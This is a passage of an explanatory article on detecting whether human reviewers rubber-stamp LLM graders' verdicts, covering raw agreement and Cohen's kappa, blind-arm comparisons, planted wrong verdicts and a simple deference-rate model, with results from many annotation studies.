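# Detecting whether human raters defer to automated graders, using known-answer checks

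## How people check AI-graded evaluations, and what deference means

An AI-graded evaluation is a test of an AI system in which another AI system, usually a large language model, marks the answers. The marking model is an automated grader, which many papers call an LLM judge or an autograder. Its verdict is the mark it gives to one answer, either a score or right or wrong. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes such evaluations as a growing part of how organisations measure AI, because they can handle many answers and apply one standard to different models.

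Automated graders make mistakes, so researchers often ask people to review a sample of the grades and then publish the share on which the reviewers and the grader agreed, often around 90 percent. This agreement is good evidence about the grader if the reviewers worked out the grades for themselves, but almost no evidence if they tended to accept whatever grade it gave. Readers cannot tell from the percentage which happened. Accepting a grade because the grader gave it, whether or not it is correct, is deference. Researchers can test for it by including items whose correct grades they know but the reviewers do not.

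### From task to verdict

*RobustMAD* (2026), a benchmark for small AI models that inspect factory products from photographs, uses a typical grading workflow. In one item, the model under test receives a photograph of a broken glass bottle and has to say whether the product has any visible defects. It answers that the rim has a chip with rough, jagged edges. The automated grader, OpenAI's GPT-5, then receives the question, the image, a reference answer, the model's answer and a rubric (written marking instructions). The rubric has scales from 1 to 5 for technical accuracy, comprehensiveness, relevance and style, plus an overall score and a yes-or-no flag for factual accuracy. GPT-5 gives this answer 5 for technical accuracy but 4 for comprehensiveness and 4 overall, explaining that the model left out where on the rim the damage was.

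The choice of grader can change an evaluation's result. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025) had three graders decide whether YouTube videos supported the claims that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro attributed to them. All three used the same prompt on the same 11,943 claim-video pairs, but the share of claims judged unsupported ranged from 3.7 to 18.7 percent across graders.

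Running a grader again does not show whether it is right. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as graders and found that one of them, Qwen 3 8B, gave almost identical verdicts on repeated runs but favoured one of the two answer positions. That position won roughly 69 percent of the time, even though the researchers presented every pair in both orders. The check has to come from outside the grader, which in practice means from people. The human check matters more in *RobustMAD* because GPT-5 generated the reference answers as well as grading, and a model may favour answers that resemble its own.

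People can read only a little of the output, though. Five experts reviewed verdicts on 370 of *RobustMAD*'s 7,380 open-ended questions. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 32,340 chatbot replies to users who had challenged an earlier answer, and one expert labelled 320 of them, about 1 percent. Confidence in the other 99 percent depends largely on what that small sample means.

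### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest summary of a review is raw agreement, the share of items on which reviewer and grader gave the same label. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long data-analysis tasks, includes a full count for 450 answers that both a grader and a human reviewer marked as correct or wrong:

| | Reviewer: wrong | Reviewer: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
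| **Grader: wrong** | 212 | 9 | 221 |
| **Grader: correct** | 22 | 207 | 229 |
| **Total** | 234 | 216 | 450 |

The grader and the reviewers gave the same label to 212 + 207 = 419 answers, a raw agreement of 93.1 percent. The grader passed 22 answers that reviewers failed, and failed only 9 that reviewers passed.

Some of that agreement would arise by luck. Two people who labelled the answers by tossing coins would match about half the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

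κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each side uses each label. Here the grader marked 49.1 percent of answers wrong and the reviewers marked 52.0 percent wrong. If their labels were independent, both would choose "wrong" on about 25.5 percent of items and "correct" on about 24.4 percent, so chance agreement is about 50 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.931 − 0.500) / (1 − 0.500), or 0.86. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

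Kappa matters most when one label is much more common than the other. If the grader fails five of 100 answers and the reviewer fails a different five, they agree on 90 answers but never agree that an answer is bad, and kappa is slightly below zero. Researchers disagree about what to do in such cases. Kappa can also be very low on imbalanced samples when the raters are competent, so *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) instead uses raw agreement and two coefficients that are less sensitive to the imbalance, PABAK and Gwet's AC1.

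The choice of statistic can decide whether a grader passes. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of AI-written situation reports (briefings on an unfolding emergency), used a planned threshold of 0.7 for agreement with human labels. All four graders reached it on raw agreement, but only one did on kappa. One of the three that fell short, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 0.76 on reports by professionals but 0.47 on the machine-written ones.

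Norman and colleagues measured the gap between raw agreement and kappa across about 541,000 judgments, using graders from nine providers and three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers for which human experts had picked a winner or called a tie, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33 to 41 percentage points for all 21 graders. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, with raw agreement of 84.9 percent. The gap was smaller on the other two benchmarks, averaging about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

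Chance agreement probably explains less than half of the gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues report raw agreement of 85 percent and a kappa of about 0.48. They put chance agreement at about one third, which would give a kappa near 0.78. Most of the difference seems to come from human ties, which they leave out of the raw figure but appear to include in kappa. Their advice to publish a chance-corrected figure beside the raw one is still sound, but the audit does not show that agreement overstates quality by 40 points.

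*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the medical literature, found kappas between graders and human experts from 0.59 to 0.88 across ten studies, with a median of 0.78. It also describes a grader, Claude Opus 4.6, whose kappa was 0.78 when it checked ordinary medical concepts and 0.24 when the researchers had altered the concepts, so a good score on one kind of item may not carry over to another. Researchers also compare how often people agree with the grader to how often they agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbots for undesirable behaviour, six annotators agreed with the grader 86.7 percent of the time and with one another 88.9 percent of the time.

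### What the reviewers could see

Neither statistic records whether the reviewer had the verdict in view while deciding, and practice on this point varies a good deal.

Some teams hide the automated grader's verdict from human raters. For *Edit Recommendation* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict the next change a user will ask for, a human annotator judged 100 predictions without seeing the grader's results. The annotator and the grader agreed on 93, with a kappa of 0.86. The grader's label was the majority of three votes. Agreement was 95 percent where the votes were unanimous, but 50 percent on the four items where they split two to one. The reviewers for *LongDS-Bench* likewise saw only the question, the correct answer and the model's response. *Tiny Moves* (2026), on refining scientific hypotheses, also hid each rater's labels from the other rater.

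Other teams show raters the automated grader's verdict and ask whether it is right. In *RobustMAD*, five experts saw GPT-5's score and explanation, then typed "y" or "n". Agreement was 93.8 percent. *RobustMAD* acknowledges that blind scoring would reduce anchoring (the pull of a score the rater has already seen), but notes that assigning five related scores to hundreds of answers is slow and tiring. The experts who reviewed the verdicts had not checked the reference answers, which the paper presents as a guard against anchoring. This would keep them from defending their own earlier work, but the score they were shown could still anchor them. Agreeing also took less effort than disagreeing, because only an "n" required a written reason.

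*Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026), on answering questions about hours of footage, used a similar design. Two annotators saw each of 300 right-or-wrong verdicts from the grader and judged whether it was correct. The paper counts a verdict as upheld unless both annotators rejected it. They both rejected three, so 99.0 percent were upheld. Counted separately, the annotators' judgments agreed with the grader 95.8 percent of the time.

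Researchers often don't report whether their human annotators saw the automated grader's labels. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello report that their graders agreed with two human annotators on between 80 and 95 percent of claims, but not whether the annotators had seen the graders' labels. Alnasser and colleagues state that their second annotator, who labelled 100 replies, was blind to both the grader and the first annotator. They don't say this about the first annotator, whose 320 labels are the ones they compare with the grader's. These annotators may well have worked blind. But seeing a verdict can change the label a person gives, so a reader who doesn't know whether the annotators saw one can't tell how far a figure like 90 percent reflects independent agreement.

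Reporting guidance has not caught up with this. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which the US standards agency NIST invited comments on a draft guide in early 2026, describes consistent practice in AI evaluation as only beginning to emerge. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, developers should state whether they validated an automated grader against people, against another grader or not at all. If they used people, they should also report the level of agreement and the reviewers' number and qualifications. *LLJ Cards*, by Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), offers a longer checklist of 45 questions on topics including the prompt, the use of hard cases, tests of validity and reliability, and the harm that wrong results could do. None of the questions is about whether human reviewers saw the grader's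 labels. Norman and colleagues propose a validation protocol in which researchers report kappa, swap the order of answers, repeat runs and use at least two benchmarks, but no step covers whether reviewers saw the labels.

### Four ways to get high agreement

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 AI verdicts on product photographs and accepts 94. That number could have at least four explanations.

The reviewer may have judged every photograph and reached the same grades as the grader. People usually take a high figure to mean this kind of honest agreement. If the grader had given the broken bottle a 2 instead of a 4, this reviewer would have objected.

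Or the reviewer may have deferred to the grader, answering "y" because the explanation was fluent and mentioned the rim, and there were 60 more to get through. In that case, the reviewer would also have answered "y" to an equally fluent explanation for a 2. Even a conscientious person can defer without noticing, because checking an argument already on the page feels a lot like making a judgment.

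A reviewer can also look hard and still be unable to tell whether the verdict is right. For example, the question may be whether a pin on a circuit board is slightly bent, and the photograph is blurred. The reviewer has no grounds for an "n", so they let the verdict stand. This looks like deference, but urging the reviewer to be more careful will not help, while a sharper image or a reviewer with more expertise might.

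A reviewer who has good evidence that the grader is right more often than people are on a certain type of item may accept its verdict when in doubt, while still overruling plain mistakes. This is a reasonable way to get accurate grades, and a reviewer who always relies on their own judgment may do worse. But using those reviews to evaluate the grader is circular, because the reviewer's agreement on doubtful items reflects their existing trust in the grader.

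All four reviewers can end up with 94 acceptances because a tally of acceptances leaves out the reasons for them. When a grader is right most of the time, a reviewer who judges carefully and one who accepts every verdict will give the same answer on nearly every item. Their answers differ only where the grader is wrong, and in an ordinary sample those items are few and unidentified. Kappa doesn't solve this problem because it only corrects for matches that occur by chance when two raters decide separately, so a reviewer who copied every verdict would score a perfect 1.

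An ordinary sample lacks wrong verdicts, so a known-answer check adds them. The test designer attaches deliberately wrong verdicts to some items whose correct grades are already certain, then mixes these planted errors into the reviewer's normal work. A reviewer who judges each item will reject most of the planted errors, while one who copies the verdicts will accept them. This lets the designer estimate a deference rate, the share of items on which the reviewer copies the verdict instead of judging. A second group of reviewers, the blind arm, grades the same items without seeing any verdicts. If they also get an item wrong, it was probably too hard, and accepting the planted error there is weak evidence of deference. Sensible trust is the hardest of the four to isolate, because a reviewer with good reason to rely on the grader will also accept some planted errors. Those acceptances should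 fall mostly on items that the blind arm finds difficult, so sensible trust is a weaker explanation when a reviewer also accepts planted errors on easy items.

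## Comparing reviewers who see the verdict with reviewers who do not

The simplest test for deference needs no answer key. A test designer randomly splits reviewers into two arms that grade the same answers using the same rubric. One arm sees the automated grader's verdict on each answer and can keep or change it, while the blind arm grades without seeing the verdicts. The designer then compares how often each arm agrees with the grader. Because the reviewers were assigned randomly and graded the same answers, a difference too large to be chance must come from seeing the verdicts.

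Suppose reviewers who don't see the grader's verdict agree with it on 75 of 100 answers, and reviewers who do see it agree on 90. Researchers who tested only the second group would report 90 percent agreement, and 15 points of that would come from showing the verdict. With 100 answers per group, the margin of error on this difference is about 10 points. It is wider when there are only a few reviewers, because one unusually trusting reviewer can shift the whole group's agreement rate.

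A small difference is harder to interpret. If blind reviewers already agree with the grader on 95 of 100 answers, reviewers who copy every verdict will agree with it on only five more. The sample therefore needs a fair number of answers on which people and the grader tend to disagree.

The same reviewers can also serve in both arms, grading some answers blind and others with the verdict visible. Or each reviewer can grade an answer blind, then see the verdict and revise. The annotators for *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual dataset of clues about speakers, worked in this order. The designer has to keep the original grades, because they are the data for the blind arm.

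### What crowdworkers did with GPT-4's labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran this kind of comparison in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 crowdworkers, who made more than 7,000 annotations. The workers labelled conversations rather than grading AI answers, but the task was similar because a language model had already chosen some labels and a person had to decide which ones were right.

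The main material was 200 quotes from small-group discussions in New York about COVID-19 resources and vaccine decisions. Community workers had written 20 labels for these discussions, such as "Employers" for speakers whose workplace influenced a health decision. A quote could have several labels or none. Five people labelled each quote in each condition, and nobody worked in more than one condition.

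The control group saw no suggestions. A second group saw GPT-4's labels in a list headed "Suggested tags", a third saw the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", and a fourth found GPT-4's labels already highlighted on the answer form. Schroeder and colleagues also repeated the "Suggested tags" condition with labels from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. For a partial replication, they ran the control and the GPT-4 "Suggested tags" condition on 200 quotes from Boston conversations before the city's 2021 mayoral election, using a different set of 41 labels.

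Their measure of agreement was the overlap between the model's labels and the crowd's. For each quote,

overlap = (labels that both the model and the crowd chose) / (labels that the model chose)

A label counted as the crowd's choice if at least three of the five annotators had picked it. Schroeder and colleagues then repeated the calculation with stricter thresholds. The results for GPT-4 on the New York quotes were:

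| Annotators who had to pick a label | No suggestions | GPT-4's labels shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the labels. Highlighting the labels on the form had the strongest effect at the strictest threshold, where it produced the 38 percent. Workers rated the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not the heading mentioned AI.

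These workers do not seem to have clicked through without reading. Each answered two check questions, which Schroeder and colleagues had chosen because nearly everyone in an earlier group gave the same answer. The failure rate was 11.6 percent overall and did not change significantly when people saw suggestions. On the New York quotes, workers who saw GPT-4's labels took longer, an average of 66 to 79 seconds per quote against 54 seconds in the control group, although they may have spent some of the extra time answering a question about how useful the suggestions were. They also reported more confidence in their answers.

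The checks show that workers understood the basic task, but they are weak evidence against deference. Both were easy by design, so a worker could pass them and still follow GPT-4 wherever the right label was debatable.

### How reviewed labels inflate a model's score

Researchers often score a model against an answer key of labels that people have reviewed. If the reviewers saw that model's own labels, the key is biased toward the model before scoring starts.

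Schroeder and colleagues measured the effect with F1, a common score for labelling tasks. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's labels that are in the key, with recall, the share of the key's labels that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It runs from 0 to 1, and a model needs both high precision and high recall to score well. This makes it stricter than the overlap measure, which ignores labels that the model missed.

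GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 labels was 0.47 when measured against the control group's majority labels, and 0.79 when measured against the majority labels of people who had seen its suggestions in a plain list. GPT-4's own labels were the same both times. Llama's score rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79, when the majority labels came from people who had seen Llama's labels. For one label, about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.82. The only label with no gain started at 0.81, the highest of the 20.

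This problem is older than large language models. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) studied people who corrected the output of a parser, a program that analyses the grammar of sentences. The corrected annotations were of lower quality than annotations people made from scratch, and they made the parser look better than it was.

### Experts and professional assessors

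Crowdworkers may be easier to sway than specialists, as Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge. An earlier experiment suggests that expertise is not much protection. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, asked four policy experts to assign topics to the paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one transcript without help and a different one with GPT-4's labels in view, and each of the four transcripts went to one expert in each setting. Agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose for all four:

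| Expert | Without GPT-4's labels | With GPT-4's labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.84 |

The average rose from 0.44 to 0.72. GPT-4's measured performance rose too. When the experts had worked alone, its precision was 44.0 percent and its recall 57.7 percent, for an F1 of about 0.50. When they had seen its labels, its precision was 71.4 percent and its recall 79.5 percent, for an F1 of about 0.75. This increase is similar to the one among crowdworkers.

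Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts got much faster with suggestions, going from 96 to 225 words per minute on average. (This leaves out the fourth expert, whom interruptions had slowed down.)

I would not lean hard on the exact size of the effect.

With only four experts, each one's change partly reflects which transcripts they happened to get. Choi and colleagues report an extremely small p-value, but their test treats every paragraph as independent, even though the same four experts labelled them all.

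A larger comparison comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation programme at NIST. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) had NIST's assessors judge whether a cited passage fully, partly or not at all supported a sentence in an AI-written answer. GPT-4o judged the same pairs. Assessors gave the same grade as GPT-4o on 56 percent of 6,742 pairs when they worked from scratch, and on 72 percent of 4,165 pairs when they could see its grade. But the two sets of pairs came from different topics, so easier material may explain some of the 16-point gap.

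A companion study, *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024), tested whether relevance ratings from assessors and from a GPT-4o grader put 77 search systems in the same order. On single topics, the rank correlation (1 means an identical order) averaged 0.55 when assessors worked alone and 0.72 when they saw the grader's ratings. In a middle condition, the grader removed passages it considered irrelevant but assessors did not see its other ratings, and the correlation was 0.62, so the filtering may account for part of the rise. When the systems were ranked across all the topics in each condition, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.89 in all three. The topics again differed between conditions, but showing assessors the grader's ratings seems to have made little difference to the overall ranking. Showing them would matter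 more for a claim that individual ratings are right.

The gap is widest in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), though this comparison is also the weakest. The study used an automated grader to decide whether later papers matched research ideas that a model had predicted. An expert first labelled 80 pairs of ideas and papers blind, then reconsidered the disagreements after reading the grader's verdicts and reasons. The expert ended up accepting 36 of the grader's 40 matches (90 percent). In a follow-up with eight blind annotators, the grader's precision was only 0.456.

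We can't confidently attribute the whole drop to blinding, because the reviewers and the sample had changed too. The eight annotators also barely agreed with one another (Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.135). Li and colleagues treat the 90 percent as optimistic and do not cite it as the grader's precision, but they warn against taking the blind labels as definitive. The original procedure was still biased toward agreement with the grader, because the expert went back only to the disagreements, and a second look at those could raise agreement but never lower it.

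### When people correct the suggestions

Some annotators do resist suggested labels. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) asked 21 students to label tweets about government measures against the pandemic as unrelated to the measures, neutral, supportive or critical. One group of seven saw no suggestions. Another saw suggestions from a fixed model trained on 200 tweets labelled by experts. The last group saw suggestions from a model that kept learning from each student's answers.

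Students with the fixed model accepted 73 percent of its suggestions in the first round and 72 percent in the second, while those with the updating model accepted 68 and 69 percent. If the students had begun to trust the suggestions more and check them less, acceptance should have risen. They also made many sensible-looking corrections, such as changing 99 suggestions from "comment" to "unrelated" in the fixed-model group. The model had been right on about 68 percent of the expert-labelled tweets that the researchers held back for testing, so rejecting more than a quarter of its suggestions is roughly what one would expect from careful reviewers.

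This is evidence against the idea that people accept whatever they see, but it has limits. Beck and colleagues excluded one student who had spent less than a second per tweet and accepted nearly every suggestion. That makes sense for building a clean dataset, but a deference test is meant to find such reviewers. The 72 percent acceptance rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how often students would have chosen the same labels on their own.

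A much smaller trial also found little effect. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), a paper on labelling the emotions in texts, two annotators checked a model's labels on 40 fragments and agreed with them 70 to 80 percent of the time. When the researchers hid the labels, agreement fell only slightly but the work took about 50 percent longer, so they went back to showing them. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. A team can limit the extra time by having only some reviewers work blind, or by blinding only some of the answers. Full blinding is also feasible for a modest sample. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how users evaluate language models, the three people who checked the grader saw neither its scores nor which model had helped produce each text.

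### Whether the shift is an improvement

A gap between the arms shows that the verdicts influenced people, but not that they made people's grades worse. In the example of 100 answers, suppose each answer is either right or wrong and the blind arm grades 80 of them correctly. Seeing the verdicts moves 15 grades toward the grader, which raises agreement with it to 90 percent. The arm that sees the verdicts then gets 95 correct if the grader was right about all 15, or 65 if it was wrong about all 15.

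On the 60 tweets in the German study that had expert labels, students without suggestions were 71 percent accurate, and students with the fixed model's suggestions were 91 percent accurate. The suggestions matched the expert label 97 percent of the time, probably because the model had trained on the same tweets. Students without suggestions must therefore have agreed with the model on roughly 70 percent of these tweets, and those with them on roughly 90 percent. The shift toward the model was large, as it was for Schroeder and colleagues, but here it made the labels better. The gain doesn't prove that the students judged carefully, since a student who copied every suggestion would have scored 97 percent.

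Thakur and colleagues looked for a similar improvement by asking another person to judge 537 of the pairs on which GPT-4o and a NIST assessor had disagreed. This judge, working from scratch, agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the assessor, by 51 percent to 31 percent among pairs from the blind condition. Some assessors had missed supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage. Seeing a grader's label can help reviewers catch such mistakes by prompting them to reread the text. *WhoSaidIt* describes a similar case, in which a model took the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian, a clue that annotators had overlooked.

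But a sample of disagreements leaves out the cases that matter most for detecting deference, those in which an assessor saw a wrong grade from GPT-4o and accepted it. Because the two grades agreed, these cases could never go to the extra judge. Finding them requires an answer key or planted errors.

A second model's labels are a poor substitute for an answer key. When Schroeder and colleagues scored Llama against GPT-4's labels, its F1 was 0.62, compared with 0.44 against labels from people working alone. Thakur and colleagues likewise found that another Llama model agreed with GPT-4o far more than with the assessors. Models can agree because they interpret the task the same way, even when that interpretation is wrong.

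### Questions without a settled answer

For some tasks, nobody can write a full answer key. The annotators in Schroeder and colleagues' study often disagreed about the labels even without suggestions. GPT-4's score of 0.47 therefore measures its agreement with a majority of crowdworkers, who could be wrong or have read the labels differently. On "Health Education & Support", where its F1 was only 0.20, GPT-4 may have interpreted the label differently.

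In the control group's majority labels, only four quotes were marked as mentioning a health decision based on data, the fewest for any of the three personal motivations on the list. When annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions in a plain list, the count rose to 19 and the label tied for second. A health agency could draw quite different conclusions from the two sets of labels about what persuades people to get vaccinated.

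What counts as an error depends on the purpose of the evaluation. If researchers want to know how people see something, such as whether a chatbot's reply comes across as rude, then the blind arm's judgments are what they want to measure. Any pull toward the grader distorts that measurement, even if the grader's view is reasonable.

If the grader is supposed to apply a written rubric, the designer can often build a partial answer key. The designer can keep only the items on which nearly all blind reviewers agree, as Schroeder and colleagues did for their check questions, or have experts settle their differences. Beck and colleagues' four experts unanimously labeled only a little over half of the 200 tweets, so the researchers combined the experts' labels statistically, and the experts then reviewed and agreed on the results. The first method leaves out disputed items, where reviewers have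 the most room to defer, and the second requires experts to reach a defensible answer. Where they can't, researchers can still publish each arm's agreement rate and spread of labels to show how much seeing the verdicts changes reviewers' labels.

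## Planting wrong verdicts and computing a deference rate

A blind arm shows how much a grader's verdicts influence raters, but not how many wrong verdicts raters accept. Counting those requires verdicts already known to be wrong, and planting them is the surest way to get them.

Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, propose planting wrong labels in research on search engines, where language models increasingly decide which documents are relevant to a query. They describe a "rubber-stamp effect", in which people who check a model's labels come to approve them out of trust or tiredness. Their safeguard, borrowed from vigilance tests in security work, is to flip some labels at random, or add deliberately misleading ones, and reward reviewers who catch them. If reviewers miss the flipped labels, their approval of the rest means little. Their proposal leaves open how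 to build the items, how many to use and how to turn the misses into a rate.

### Gold questions

Known-answer items are much older than automated graders. People who pay for online work have long slipped "gold questions" into it, ordinary-looking questions whose answers they already know. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of the field, explains that software can then score each worker and estimate how far to trust them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) repeats a rule of thumb from earlier research that the number of gold questions should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, so a worker who labels 400 images would get 20 gold questions.

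*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) used a similar method for code review, measuring how often a second person or a language model caught bugs that someone had deliberately inserted. The human contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on a task and still caught far fewer bugs than the models, in some cases because they lacked specialist knowledge.

Those contractors worked without a model's help, so they had no verdict to defer to. They missed bugs because the bugs were hard to find. A gold question on its own therefore measures how well people judge. A planted error also measures how readily they go along with a wrong verdict, so the designer has to separate the two effects.

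### Building the items

The designer needs answers that are beyond serious doubt. For mathematics, a program can often supply them. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as graders, used algebra software to recognise correct solutions even in unusual notation. Most other subjects need experts. For *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues worked with business and finance specialists to write 160 questions with reference answers. Each question took about an hour, and the team verified each answer at least twice. Three analysts then marked each of 1,200 model answers as correct, incorrect or "not sure". The team dropped the 13 percent on which the analysts reached no consensus or agreed they were not sure.

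Using a language model to write the answer key is quick but risky. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench and found 15 of them wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as zero, when it is 3. With that answer in the key, the test would penalise any reviewer who calculated the area correctly.

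A test needs some planted errors that pass bad answers and some that fail good ones, because some reviewers are lenient and tend to mark answers as correct whatever the grader decided. These reviewers would look deferential if every planted error passed a bad answer, and vigilant if every planted error failed a good one.

Real graders make both kinds of mistake, though not equally often. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models check AI-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Most of the models approved more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. About 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid, so out of 1,000 pieces, a grader with exactly those rates would wrongly pass about 56 and wrongly fail 37. Roughly 60 percent of its mistakes would be wrong passes. *SLMJury* measured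 this split directly and found it was similar, with its three best graders accepting an incorrect answer in 60 to 65 percent of their errors. A designer who has no better information could plant three wrong passes for every two wrong fails.

The difficulty of the answers whose verdicts are flipped matters as much as the direction of the flip. If the designer flips verdicts on easy answers, reviewers will catch planted errors unlike the ones they miss in normal work. Automated graders tend to go wrong on questions they cannot answer themselves. In the study by Krumdick and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B had an agreement score with the human analysts of 0.62 on questions it had answered correctly, but 0.21 on questions it had answered incorrectly. *SLMJury*'s graders sometimes marked correct solutions to competition problems wrong because the derivation was unusual.

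The best planted errors are therefore mistakes the grader really made, which the designer can find by running the grader on items with an answer key. If there are too few, the designer can choose hard items and have the same grader write an explanation for a wrong verdict on each, so that these explanations read like the grader's others and reviewers do not recognise the items as tests.

### Items with more than one defensible grade

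Some items have several reasonable ratings and no single correct one, even for experts, often because the instructions leave a word like "toxic" undefined. Most studies make raters pick just one. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) found, across 11 rating tasks and eight commercial models, that this could lead researchers to select a grader that performed as much as 30 percent worse than the one they would have chosen if raters could mark every reasonable option. On one toxicity task, Mistral Small ranked second to last under the single-choice method, which put Claude Sonnet 3.5 first, but ranked first under the multiple-choice method.

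Ambiguous items also make a deference test unreliable. Suppose a comment is toxic on one reading of the rubric and harmless on another. A reviewer asked whether the verdict is acceptable could accept either "toxic" or "harmless" in good faith, but the test would count one of those acceptances as deference.

Majority votes do not reliably remove these items. Three experts might all find both grades defensible but choose "harmless" out of habit, and the vote would look unanimous. Guerdan and colleagues prove that single-choice ratings cannot reveal how many raters found both options reasonable, unless the instructions include an option such as "maybe" for those cases. The people who write the answer key should therefore mark every grade they could defend, and the designer should keep only items with only one defensible grade. For ratings that compare chatbot answers, *Incentivizing High-Quality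 Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) similarly recommends using comparisons with a highly certain result. However, the test then covers only clear-cut items, and people may defer more on doubtful ones.

### How many errors reviewers should meet

Planted errors make the grader look less accurate than it is. If it gets 10 percent of 1,000 ordinary verdicts wrong, adding 50 planted errors and 50 known-answer items with correct verdicts raises the share of wrong verdicts to 14 percent. Adding 200 of each raises it to 21 percent, about twice the normal rate. Reviewers who keep finding mistakes may start to check more carefully, and the test would then understate how much they usually defer.

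*Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* cites research in which an even distribution of gold questions gave the most precise work. For a deference test, an even mix of good and bad answers is reasonable, but if half the grader's verdicts were wrong, reviewers would quickly learn not to trust it. It is better to spread the planted errors thinly over a long stretch of work.

Rewards raise the same problem. Paying reviewers to find errors, as Dietz and colleagues suggest, may well keep them alert, but a designer who wants to know how reviewers behave without the reward has to measure that first.

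### The deference model

In the simplest model, a reviewer copies the automated grader's verdict on each item with probability d, the deference rate. Otherwise, the reviewer judges the item independently and is right with probability a.

When the verdict is correct, the reviewer agrees with it if they copy it or if they judge correctly. Their agreement rate on correct verdicts is

A1 = d + (1 − d)a

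When the verdict is wrong, the reviewer agrees if they copy it or if they judge the item and get it wrong too. (With only two grades, every mistake is the same mistake.) Their agreement rate on wrong verdicts is

A0 = d + (1 − d)(1 − a)

Adding the two equations removes a:

A1 + A0 = 2d + (1 − d) = 1 + d

so

d = A1 + A0 − 1

Suppose a reviewer accepts 46 of 50 correct verdicts and 34 of 50 planted errors. Then A1 is 0.92, A0 is 0.68 and the deference rate d is 0.60. The designer can also calculate the reviewer's accuracy when not deferring, a = (A1 − d) / (1 − d) = 0.32 / 0.40 = 0.80.

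Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, published a more general version of this model, in which people always form their own view and then switch to the AI's answer with some probability if the two differ. With two possible labels, both models give the same equations, so we cannot tell from the data whether a reviewer never looked at the item or looked, disagreed and gave in. To test their model, they had 60 people sort noisy photographs into 16 categories, sometimes with an AI's suggestions in view. Another 75 people answered before seeing the suggestions, so the researchers could observe switching directly. The switching rates they inferred for the first group using the model closely tracked those they observed in the second.

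When there are more than two grades, a reviewer's own mistake is less likely to match the planted one. On a five-point scale, a reviewer who is right 80 percent of the time and spreads their mistakes evenly would match a planted wrong score by accident only 5 percent of the time, so the share of planted errors they accept is already close to d. In practice, mistakes cluster near the right score, so when the right score is 5, a planted 4 would produce more accidental matches than a planted 1.

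### Unequal difficulty and the blind arm

The formula d = A1 + A0 − 1 assumes that the reviewer is equally accurate on items with correct verdicts and items with wrong ones, which fails if the planted errors are harder to judge. For example, a reviewer who never defers might be right on 95 percent of the items with correct verdicts but only 70 percent of those with wrong ones. Their A1 is then 0.95 and their A0 is 0.30, so the formula gives a deference rate of 0.25 when the true rate is zero.

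A small real case shows the ambiguity. For *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), Guo had one annotator look for wrong labels in collections of difficult images, showing them each image and its label but no model's output. On control images with a known answer, the annotator missed 4 of 14 wrong labels and never flagged a correct one. A1 is therefore 1, A0 is 0.29 and the formula gives a deference rate of 0.29. But the annotator may not have been relying on the labels, because the images with wrong labels may have been harder to recognise.

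One solution is to take a single pool of known-answer items and choose at random which ones get a wrong verdict. Apart from chance differences, the items with wrong verdicts will be as difficult as the rest. But most of the wrong verdicts will fall on items that the grader would have got right, so they will not resemble its real mistakes.

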